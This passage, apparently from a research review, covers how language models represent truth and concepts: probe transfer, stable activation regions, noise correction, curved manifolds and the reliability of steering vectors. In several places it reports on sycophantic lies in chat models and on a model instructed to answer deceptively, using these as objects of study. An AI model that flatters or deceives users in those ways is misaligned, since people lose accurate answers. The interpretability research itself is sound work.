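$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

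The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$, so they look almost opposite. But if the test activations have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the new measure gives $(9 - 0.09)/(9 + 0.09) = 0.98$. On these data, the two probes rank statements almost identically.

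Across pairs of domains, this measure predicted probe transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained on the test domain, where it is nearly perfect. Any probe that closely agrees with it must do well too. The measure also can't predict performance on an edge case without labelled examples of it, because training the second probe requires them. Still, the result shows that a wide angle between two probes is poor evidence of fragmentation.

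### Removing the shared directions

To look for specific directions, Ying and colleagues removed the general ones. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the operation

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\, v$$

leaves an activation with no component along $v$. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction, and trained another on what remained. Several rounds gave several perpendicular directions that all worked broadly. The first was between 85 per cent accurate, on logic, and 100 per cent accurate, on a simulation of insider trading.

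They then removed these directions, along with some shared by only certain domains, and trained new probes on single domains. Most of the new probes still worked on their own domain but were close to chance on others. The model therefore has several records of whether a statement is true, some shared and some local. This redundancy resembles the fracture Kumar and colleagues describe, although the shared records don't fit their account.

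A second method, LEACE, removes all the information a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while newly trained probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data. These new probes now transferred to some types and failed completely on others. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, in which subspaces shared by three to six domains had the most capacity. This model matched the pattern better than either one universal direction or a set of isolated directions.

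Different models also seem to organise the pieces in a similar way. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares separate truth directions for many categories of fact in fourteen small models. The angles among these directions formed a similar pattern in every pair of models, with a mean agreement of 0.798 after correction for measurement error. The pattern was absent from the embeddings that enter the first layer, so the models build it during processing. If the directions were accidents of training, each model would probably arrange them differently.

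Further training of a model can change how close its representation of an unusual case is to those of ordinary ones. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five types of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, which had learned only to predict text, but 0.62 and 0.59 for the chat versions. They suggest that chat training moves the model's representation of sycophancy away from those of other falsehoods, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more strongly, so the gap depends partly on how the probe is trained.

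### A smooth surface on which probes stop working

A probe can also fail to transfer when the model's representation is smooth rather than fragmented. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number predictions closely matched the curve's mean and spread. The researchers call the model's internal estimate of these quantities a belief. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth, strongly curved line, which the researchers call a belief manifold.

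They then trained a linear probe for each of nine values of the mean. Together, these linear field probes identified the right value 87 per cent of the time at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last, and probes for neighbouring values pointed in similar directions. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs, and its performance declined steadily as pairs got further away.

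A circle shows why. Let the activation for a value $\theta$ be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A probe that detects a small increase at $\theta$ points along the circle there, with the weights $(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$. At a point further round by an angle $\varphi$, a small increase moves the activation in the direction $(-\sin(\theta+\varphi), \cos(\theta+\varphi))$. The probe's response to it is

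$$\sin\theta\,\sin(\theta+\varphi) + \cos\theta\,\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\varphi$$

At 30 degrees the response is still 0.87. At 90 degrees it is zero, and at 180 degrees it is −1, so the probe registers every increase as a decrease. The circle has no breaks or exceptions, and it differs from a set of separate pieces in that transfer fades gradually with distance instead of dropping suddenly at a border.

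A smooth surface can also make unusual combinations hard to predict. Sarfati and colleagues traced one curve by changing only the mean and another by changing only the spread. Adding the two curves did not reproduce the activations when both quantities changed, although the additive formula from the smooth view suggests it would. A model could therefore represent an uncommon pairing of two common values smoothly, but in a place that can't be predicted from how it represents each value separately. These experiments involve only numbers, which have a more obvious distance between them than kinds of statement do.

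### Whether the model uses the direction that a probe finds

Even a probe that transfers may read a direction that later layers don't use. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the log ratio of their probabilities.

Steering along domain-specific directions raised this number by 0.05 on average, multiplying the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, multiplying the odds by about 0.93. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so. Both effects are small, and steering vectors are often unreliable for other reasons.

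Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. They also suggest that a probe might build a general direction out of specific ones while the model uses only the specific ones, which would fit the patchwork account. Such a direction could be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour.

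Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe built with Bürger and colleagues' method. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 vectors. They ranked these vectors by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 vectors in each ranking had only 12 in common.

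Removing vectors that appeared on both lists changed the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of vectors that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 per cent of answers, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. So the model uses part of what the probe reads, but most of the vectors closest to the probe are not among those that matter most to the answer. The changes did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way.

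*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a sharper separation in the model Minerva-7B. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77 per cent accuracy, but removing the probe's direction did not restore the correct answer in any of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it. Removing the direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25.

The probe may have found the wrong direction for truth, so these failures don't prove that the model ignores truth. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines this possibility with the birth years of famous people in Llama 2 7B. Earlier researchers had found a direction that changes the model's answer about a birth year, so if a new probe's direction predicts the year but can't change the answer, the probe has found the wrong direction. No such direction is known for truth across all the domains that Ying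 and colleagues studied. Their negative steering result could mean that the model doesn't use a general truth direction, or only that joint training found a poor version of one.

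## How output changes when an activation is moved slightly

A probe may read a direction that later layers don't use. To test this, a researcher can move an activation slightly, leave the text unchanged and observe the output. If the output changes gradually, that suggests the model handles nearby activations in the same way. If the output barely changes and then switches suddenly, the activation may have crossed a border between two separate pieces of the representation, though a model that applies one rule to every case can also produce this pattern.

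### What to measure around a point

Treat the later layers as a function $F$ that turns an activation $h$ into an output, such as the activation at the last layer. For a small move $\delta$,

$$F(h+\delta) \approx F(h) + J(h)\,\delta$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the output changes as one number in the activation changes. To see whether the slope itself changes, a researcher can compare a move forwards with an equal move backwards:

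$$F(h+\delta) - 2F(h) + F(h-\delta)$$

This second difference is zero where the response is a straight line and large where the slope changes quickly.

A further measurement concerns the arrangement of the activations, not the output. Close up, a smooth surface looks like a flat sheet, its tangent plane. The further a point's neighbours lie from that plane, the more the surface curves there. (The curvature of a model's training loss with respect to its parameters is a different quantity.)

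Suppose a researcher moves an activation in equal steps from its value for text A to its value for text B. At each point, they record how far the output has moved from its starting point, as a share of the total:

| Share of the way from A to B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative output distance | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |

The largest step is 0.90, and the second differences are 0.01, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.01. If the response were even, all five steps would be 0.20 and the second differences would all be zero. Someone who measured only the slope at the start would expect a total change of 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, a tenth of the actual change.

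A finer grid might show that the middle step is a steep slope rather than a break. The later layers of a transformer compute a continuous function, so any apparent jump becomes a slope when measured in small enough steps. Whether a response counts as sharp therefore depends on the scale of measurement.

### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

*Interim research report* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) described this pattern in GPT-2. Researchers call the flat part around an activation an activation plateau. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied it in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the activation after the first layer, at the last token of prompt A, with a blend of the activations for prompts A and B, and measured how far the final output moved:

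$$d(\alpha) = \big\|F(A) - F\big(A + \alpha(B - A)\big)\big\|$$

They did this for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", for which the model's top predictions were "quiet" and "a". In Qwen2 0.5B, the output for this pair barely changed near either end of the path and jumped in between. For a pair that differed only in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly along the path. Janiak and colleagues infer that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions and similar ones usually share a region. The contrast between the two kinds of pair was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. The researchers suggest that more capable models make precise distinctions even between similar prompts.

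The researchers then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. Jumps in the output were steeper in larger models. In untrained models the output changed almost linearly, and the change became sharper as training went on. The researchers also coloured flat slices of activation space by the output at each point. Early in training, the colours blended into one another. Later they formed solid blocks with sharp borders, and some blocks appeared to split. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

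These stable regions are much larger than the linear pieces that mathematicians usually count in neural networks. In a network whose units are either on or off, each pattern of active units gives a different linear function, so the network divides its input space into a vast number of tiny pieces. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign along paths that seemed to cross a single border between stable regions, though they describe this evidence about size as indirect. A large number of linear pieces therefore doesn't make a representation fragmented, because many of them can act together as one region.

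The jumps are weaker evidence about real texts than they seem. No word is halfway between "very" and "in", so the middle of the path consists of activations that ordinary text probably never produces. A good model also has to predict different words after unrelated prompts, and if it does so confidently, its output has to switch somewhere along the path.

### Borders as noise correction

A sharp border could even be a sign of a clean, shared concept. Concept directions in superposition overlap slightly, which is why a French sentence unrelated to volcanoes scored 0.05 on the volcano direction in the earlier example. Many small errors like this could add up unless later layers treat them as zero. Later layers could do this by responding very little below a cut-off and fully above it. The output would then be flat around each clean value and change sharply between them, even if every sentence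 about volcanoes used the same direction.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, test a prediction of this explanation. If a model suppresses noise but lets real concepts through, it should respond more readily to a move along one concept's direction than to an equally large move along a mixture of two. Their main experiment used Gemma 2 9B:

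1. They took the last-token activation of a short web text at layer 2.
2. They rotated it towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer. They took the median over 30 texts.
3. They found the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which this response passed a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half of the weaker direction's largest response.
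4. They repeated this for mixtures of the two directions in different proportions.

To get a gender direction, for example, they averaged the differences between activations for sentence pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They call such directions contrastive.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the sideways moves needed to break the plateau along each direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two parts of a mixed move that just breaks it. The results closely fit a curve called a superellipse:

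$$\left(\frac{x}{a}\right)^p + \left(\frac{y}{b}\right)^p = 1$$

The exponent $p$ shows whether the model favours the pure directions. When $p = 2$, the curve is an ordinary ellipse. After scaling each direction by its own sensitivity, only the total length of the move matters, as in Pythagoras's theorem, so a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. When $p$ is above 2, the curve bulges outwards and mixtures have to go further. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, $x = y$ and $a = b$, so the total move needed is

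$$\sqrt{x^2+y^2} = a \cdot 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

This equals $a$ when $p = 2$ and rises towards $1.41a$ as $p$ grows without bound. In that limit, the two directions have independent thresholds.

More generally, $p = 2$ can't support this kind of correction because the response then depends only on $v^\top A\, v$, where $v$ is the move and $A$ is a fixed matrix. In a space with $n$ dimensions, such a formula can strengthen the response along at most $n$ independent directions, and superposition requires more than $n$ concepts. If the response is stronger along some directions than others, certain mixtures of the stronger directions will also produce a stronger response than the concepts with the weakest response do.

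In Gemma, directions meant to represent concepts had exponents above 2, and the controls stayed close to 2:

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95 per cent interval | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder vectors | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Main axes of variation (control) | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
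| Differences between randomly paired activations (control) | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random (control) | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The randomly paired differences are the strictest control, because the researchers built them the same way as the contrastive directions but without a shared concept. The contrastive result held in all six models they tested, with $p$ at about 2.3. It also held when they changed the layers, the threshold and the source of the texts. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily to 2.

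The effect is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, an activation has to move only about 5 per cent further along an even mixture than along a pure direction. The true effect may be larger, since contrastive directions are only estimates of the model's own directions. In a toy network with known concepts, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on these exact values because the toy network differs so much from a language model. They also warn that a high $p$ doesn't prove that a direction represents a concept, because in preliminary searches for directions with the highest $p$ they found some that didn't otherwise behave like concepts.

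### Real activations and imitations

If plateaus exist to correct noise, they should be more pronounced around activations that text produces than around arbitrary points nearby. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) compared real activations with imitations built by adding up sparse autoencoder vectors. Their most careful imitations matched real activations in the strength of each vector, how often the main vector is active in general, and the angles between the main vector and the others. They then pushed 1,000 activations of each kind in random directions. Real activations had the flattest plateaus, and errors in the autoencoder's reconstructions explained little of the difference.

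A sum of plausible vectors was not as well protected from noise as a real activation. This complicates the additive formula, in which an unusual combination of concepts is a new sum of familiar vectors. A rare combination in a real text might also be less protected, though the sums tested may have been combinations that no text would produce.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in larger Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They drew circles through activation space, passed every point on a circle through several layers, and measured where neighbouring points spread apart. Two unrelated real activations usually had a barrier between them, a zone where the layers spread neighbouring points strongly apart. Pairs of imitations with the same averages and correlations as real activations generally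 had no barrier. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from imitation pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model.

The layers also seemed to pull imitations towards more natural values. Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, but many imitations shrank at first. To shrink an activation, a layer has to add a vector that points against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. In later layers, the imitations grew at nearly the same rate as real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. They report that *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) had also found that feed-forward blocks are mainly responsible for the correction.

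### Which reading of a border the evidence favours

These results fit noise correction better than fragmentation. If the model were a patchwork of special cases, we would have no particular reason to expect it to respond more strongly to pure concept directions than to mixtures, or to expect imitations to become more natural as they pass through the layers. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could also come from a general robustness that the model learned in training. Or the model might push stray activations back onto a curved surface without using any fixed concept directions.

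Noise correction is compatible with separate pieces, because a model could handle ordinary and unusual cases of a task by separate mechanisms and correct noise around each. Most of the pairs in these experiments were unrelated texts, so a border between them is weak evidence about how the model divides up a single task. A border between two cases with the same answer would be more informative. For example, 1896 and 2000 were both leap years, but 1896 follows the ordinary rule and 2000 depends on the exception for years divisible by 400. If the answer "leap year" disappeared and returned between the two activations, that would suggest separate regions, though not conclusively, because the path might pass close to the activation for a non-leap year such as 1899.

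Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's exponent $p$ has a similar limitation. It comes from a median over 30 ordinary texts, so a direction could be special around most of them but not around an edge case. Studying edge cases with $p$ would require measuring it separately around unusual activations.

Correction could cause mistakes on unusual cases. For example, the activation for 1900 might differ from that for 1896 only by a weak signal meaning "century year". If layers that suppress noise removed this signal, the model would call 1900 a leap year. The representation would still be smooth, and the mistake would come from the noise suppression.

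### Testing whether activations lie on flat or curved pieces

Moving an activation at random usually takes it off the surface on which real activations lie. Mackey and colleagues study this surface in *How to track your tangent space*. If an activation is a sum of concept vectors with adjustable strengths, then strengthening or weakening a concept moves the activation along that concept's vector. The tangent plane therefore contains every vector in the sum, so it also contains the activation. On a circle centred on zero, by contrast, the tangent at any point is perpendicular to the line from the centre, so the activation has no component along it.

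Consider a surface with both parts, one straight and one circular:

$$h = (s,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

At $s = 3$ and $\theta = 0$, the activation is (3, 1, 0). Changing $s$ moves it along the first axis, and changing $\theta$ moves it along the third, so those two axes span the tangent plane. Projecting the activation onto that plane gives the straight part, (3, 0, 0), and leaves the circular part, (0, 1, 0). This separation doesn't require knowing in advance which concepts the model uses.

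Mackey and colleagues tested the method on a small network that performed two tasks. It added numbers modulo 53 using circles, and rebuilt a list of eight numbers using straight directions. When they kept only the tangent part of its activations, the network still rebuilt the lists almost perfectly, but its accuracy on addition fell to chance. Keeping only the remainder had the opposite effect.

They then tested language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. To read the tangent part and the remainder of each activation, they used a tool that multiplies an activation by the average slope of the later layers and ranks the tokens that the result promotes. They checked where relevant tokens ranked, such as the intermediate answer to a two-step question. In Qwen 2.5 7B, these tokens ranked 462nd on average for the whole activation, 137th for the tangent part, and about 9,600th for the remainder.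 Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Arithmetic was different. The remainder gave better results than the whole activation in OLMo 2 7B, and both parts did worse than the whole in Llama. The arithmetic results agree with other evidence that models use curved representations for numbers.

The answer depends on the method used to estimate the tangent plane. In the main method, the researchers found the 128 nearest neighbours of each input token's embedding and used the model's slopes to carry the directions among them forward to later layers. In the second, they found the 128 nearest activations at the later layer and took the main directions of variation among those. In OLMo, the planes from the two methods overlapped little more than random ones would. The second method's plane also contained about 98 per cent of the activation's squared length, and a plane that large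 makes almost any activation look straight.

A fragmented representation could also pass this test. If every activation is a sum of a few concepts out of many, the surface consists of many flat pieces, one for each set of active concepts, that meet at their edges. Each piece passes the test. Mackey and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, one could change a model's average slope in directions off the surface without changing its output on real activations, so those slopes may not reveal much about how the model handles real text.

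### What very low curvature can show

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reports that activations lie on a surface that is almost flat close up. He collected about 1,800 activations per layer from each of six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Around each activation he took the nearest neighbours, found the directions in which they varied most, and calculated the share of the variation those directions did not explain. This share, which he calls local PCA curvature, was about 0.00001 in every layer.

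The value depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. Take points spread evenly along an arc of a circle of radius 1, reaching an angle $t$ (in radians) on each side of the centre. Their variance is about $t^2/3$ along the tangent and $t^4/45$ away from it, so the share left over is

$$\frac{t^4/45}{t^2/3} = \frac{t^2}{15}$$

This value is about 0.018 if the arc reaches 30 degrees on each side and about 0.00001 if it reaches 0.7 degrees, even though the circle is equally curved in both cases.

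The number of directions kept matters just as much. Any 20 points fit exactly into a flat sheet with 19 dimensions, so if a researcher takes 20 neighbours and keeps 19 directions, the fit has no error even if the points are random. Mabrok gives neither the number of neighbours nor the number of directions, so it is hard to know how surprising his result is.

He estimates that the activations in his sample have about 20 dimensions in the middle layers. If 1,800 points filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the nearest one to the centre would typically be about 0.69 of the radius away, since $0.69^{20}$ is roughly 1 in 1,800. Even nearest neighbours would be far apart. This suggests that, unless the method kept too many directions, either the surface is nearly flat over long distances or the activations form tight clusters.

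Tight clusters would be evidence against the smooth view, and measuring local curvature can't rule them out. Each point's neighbours would come from its own cluster, so separate clusters could look as flat as one continuous surface. Mabrok's two-dimensional plots of the final layer show well-separated clusters, though such plots can exaggerate gaps. He also reports that the rate at which the tangent plane turns between neighbours stays bounded, but any finite sample gives a finite value, so there could still be a sharp fold between the sampled points.

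Mabrok expects smoothness to fail where a small change in a text causes a different attention head to dominate, where context suddenly settles the meaning of an ambiguous word, and where memorised examples lie away from the main surface. Such points could matter for edge cases and still barely affect a typical value for a layer.

### Small changes in the input

We can also ask whether a model treats two nearly identical inputs the same way. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) tested this in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, using in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Each example was a pair of numbers, such as 64 and 24, with the label "Foo" or "Bar". In the simplest task, a straight line separated the two labels. For the main comparison, they gave each model 128 examples, asked it to label every point on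 a 50 × 50 grid and mapped its 2,500 answers.

Standard classifiers drew a smooth border between the labels, but the language models' maps were irregular, with patches of one label inside the other's region. This was true of models from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. Adding examples raised accuracy but did not make the borders smooth. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B became accurate at about the same rate as the standard classifiers, so the difference would not have been visible from test scores alone. Reordering the examples or renaming the labels also changed the maps.

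An irregular map is weaker evidence of a fragmented representation than it looks. Each point shows only the more likely label, so if a model gives "Foo" a probability of 0.51 at one point and 0.49 at the next, the colour changes even though the probabilities are almost the same. Some of the patches probably arose this way, because storing Llama 2 7B's parameters less precisely changed its answers mainly where the two labels were about equally likely. The model also receives neighbouring grid values, such as 23 and 24, as different tokens, so a small step on the map may be a large step in activation space.

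Training Llama 3 8B on many artificial classification tasks made its borders smoother, but training it on the 128 examples left them irregular. The improvement was greater when training adjusted the model's attention layers or token embeddings and not just its output layer. Training on straight borders alone also improved its maps for curved borders and for three or four labels. The model could therefore learn a smoother method that extended to new cases, even though it had not used one at first.

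Later work shows why it is hard to draw such maps for ordinary text. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a decision boundary for whole replies and concludes that computing it exactly is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible replies of ten tokens. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) instead compares the answers of three language models and two simple classifiers, all given the same ten examples for each text they had to label. One classifier copies the labels of the most similar examples, and the other weighs features of the text. The more relevant the examples were to the text, the more closely the systems agreed. They therefore probably agree least on unusual texts, for which relevant examples are hardest to find.

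## How behaviour changes when a model is steered a long way

Small changes to an activation show how the model responds near that point. Steering usually moves the activation much further, enough to turn one answer into another, and may take it out of the region where the model behaves predictably. Researchers also tend to compute one steering vector from ordinary examples and add it to every input. If the vector fails on some inputs, the model may not use the same direction for them as for the rest.

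### Building a steering vector

A common method, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, gives an example about preferring small, immediate rewards. The model reads an offer of 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, followed once by the letter for the immediate reward and once by the letter for the delayed one. The researcher records the activation at each letter and averages the difference over $N$ such questions:

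$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(a_i^+ - a_i^-\big)$$

Here $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the activations for the answer that shows the behaviour and for the other answer. The researcher steers the model by adding $\lambda s$ to an activation $a$, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. The effect is the change in the log odds of the target answer over the other one. An increase of 1 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

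### What each view predicts

If a representation is smooth and straight, each increase in steering strength should shift the output by a similar amount, and the steering vector should also work on unusual inputs. If it is smooth but curved, this holds only over short distances. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, steering from the day at (1, 0) along the tangent (0, 1) with strength $\lambda$ moves the activation to $(1, \lambda)$, at an angle of $\arctan\lambda$. A strength of 1.25 gives the next day's angle, 51 degrees, but puts the activation 1.6 times as far from the centre as any real day. The angle stays below 90 degrees however strong the steering is, so it never reaches the following day's angle of 103 degrees.

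On the fragmented view, the steering vector averages over pieces with different directions. It should work on cases that belong to the dominant piece, but have little effect or do harm on others, even at low strength. If the representation consists of many smooth pieces, the vector should succeed or fail on whole groups of similar inputs, and strong steering should cause a sudden change at the border between pieces.

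Failure at very high strength doesn't favour any of the views, because a large enough push takes an activation outside what the model normally produces. Failures at moderate strength are more informative. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that text from Qwen3.6-27B became less coherent as uniform steering grew stronger. The same setting can also push much harder at one layer than at another. In one model in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), activations were so much longer at layer 24 than at layer 22 that the same settings pushed about 2.5 times as hard there, and the text became incoherent.

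### Vectors that push the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a chatbot's personality and attitudes. They tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the log odds. For several behaviours, nearly half the questions had a negative slope, which means that the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer.

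Where steering worked poorly, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes on opposite sides of zero. Separate pieces would produce this pattern, but so would a vector that also favours certain answer labels. In many of the datasets, the effect depended heavily on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was Yes or No, even though the researchers had balanced these labels when they built the vector. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the log odds of the target answer and 1 to those of whichever answer is labelled B. The total effect on the target is +1.5 when it is B and −0.5 when it is A. The questions then form two clusters, and half of them move the wrong way, even though they all share one direction for the behaviour.

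The labels left much of the variation unexplained. For behaviours that are hard to steer, Tan and colleagues suggest that the data may be poor, or that the model may not represent the behaviour along a line, or may treat it as several separate behaviours. The last explanation is close to the fragmented view.

They also built vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts with instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on ordinary prompts mostly kept working, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. A model's behaviour is most likely to differ on edge cases, so these results suggest that steering will work less well there.

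Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to improve the vectors by changing the contrasting prompts. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, 36 sets of questions and seven prompt formats, some of which added an instruction or five worked examples. For each combination, they built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Every format moved the average answer in the intended direction, but the share of individual answers that moved the wrong way ranged from 29 to 43 per cent across formats, and from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours. The model is old and fairly small, and it was choosing between two short answers, so the percentages may not carry over to newer models or longer text.

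### What predicted success

Braun and colleagues found two measurements that predicted which behaviours would steer well. One was agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences that went into it. The other was how well the two kinds of answer separated along the vector:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(v_+ + v_-)/2}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two kinds of answer along the vector, and $v_+$ and $v_-$ are their variances. Behaviours with higher agreement or a higher $d'$ had larger average effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

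The length of the vector gives a quick check on agreement. If $\Delta_i$ is one of the individual differences and $\theta_i$ is its angle to the vector, then

$$\|s\| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|\cos\theta_i$$

When the differences have similar lengths, a typical difference is $1/(\text{average cosine})$ times as long as the steering vector. Braun found ratios of about 2 for the most steerable behaviours (an average cosine of about 0.5) and more than 4 for the least steerable (less than 0.25). Even a good steering vector points about 60 degrees away from the difference for a typical example.

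Steering isn't necessarily reliable when the differences between contrasting prompts agree. Adding instructions to the prompts made the differences agree much more closely, probably because the same instructions shift every pair in a similar way, but steering was no more reliable. Braun accepts that the evidence is correlational and interprets low agreement as a sign that one straight direction can't capture the behaviour. Agreement could be low because the representation is curved, because it is split into several pieces, or because the set of questions is badly mixed.

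Braun also found that other directions separated the two kinds of answer almost completely, even for a behaviour on which steering worked badly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Braun fitted those directions to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate 1,000 points for almost any way of labelling them.

### Steering along a curve

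If straight steering fails because the representation is curved, steering along the curve should work better. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, the study that also compared distances between activations with differences in output:

1. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with similar ones about months, letters and ages, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28, near the output.
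2. They reduced the activations to the 64 dimensions in which they varied most, averaged those with the same correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages as an estimate of the activation manifold.
3. They averaged the output probabilities in the same way, took their square roots so that ordinary distance would measure how much two outputs differ, and drew a second curve. They call this the behaviour manifold.
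4. For pairs of answers such as Tuesday and Friday, they placed 50 points along the activation curve and 50 along a straight line. They inserted each point into 16 prompts and averaged the outputs.

Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of the line, words that weren't days sometimes became more likely than any day.

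To score each path, they compared every output $p$ with the nearest point $q$ on the behaviour curve and added up the distances over the 50 points:

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{50} -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i(t)\, q_i(t)}$$

A low score means the outputs resemble those the model produces without steering. The score can miss a direct jump, such as one from Monday to Thursday, because the outputs before and after it both look natural.

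They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that would produce those outputs. The search began on a straight line and ended nearer to the activation curve. In the last two rows of the table, an $R^2$ of 1 would mean a path lies exactly on that curve.

| Measurement | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance on the behaviour curve: along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
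| The same correlation: in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Score $E$, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Score $E$, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| $R^2$ of the path found in reverse | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| $R^2$ of the straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Another experiment used an arrangement that the model could not have learned in training. The researchers placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Steering along the sheet moved the predictions smoothly along a row or column, while steering in a straight line made them jump. A model can therefore build a usable smooth layout for an unfamiliar arrangement, at least after about 2,000 words of examples.

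### Why a straight line fails on a circle

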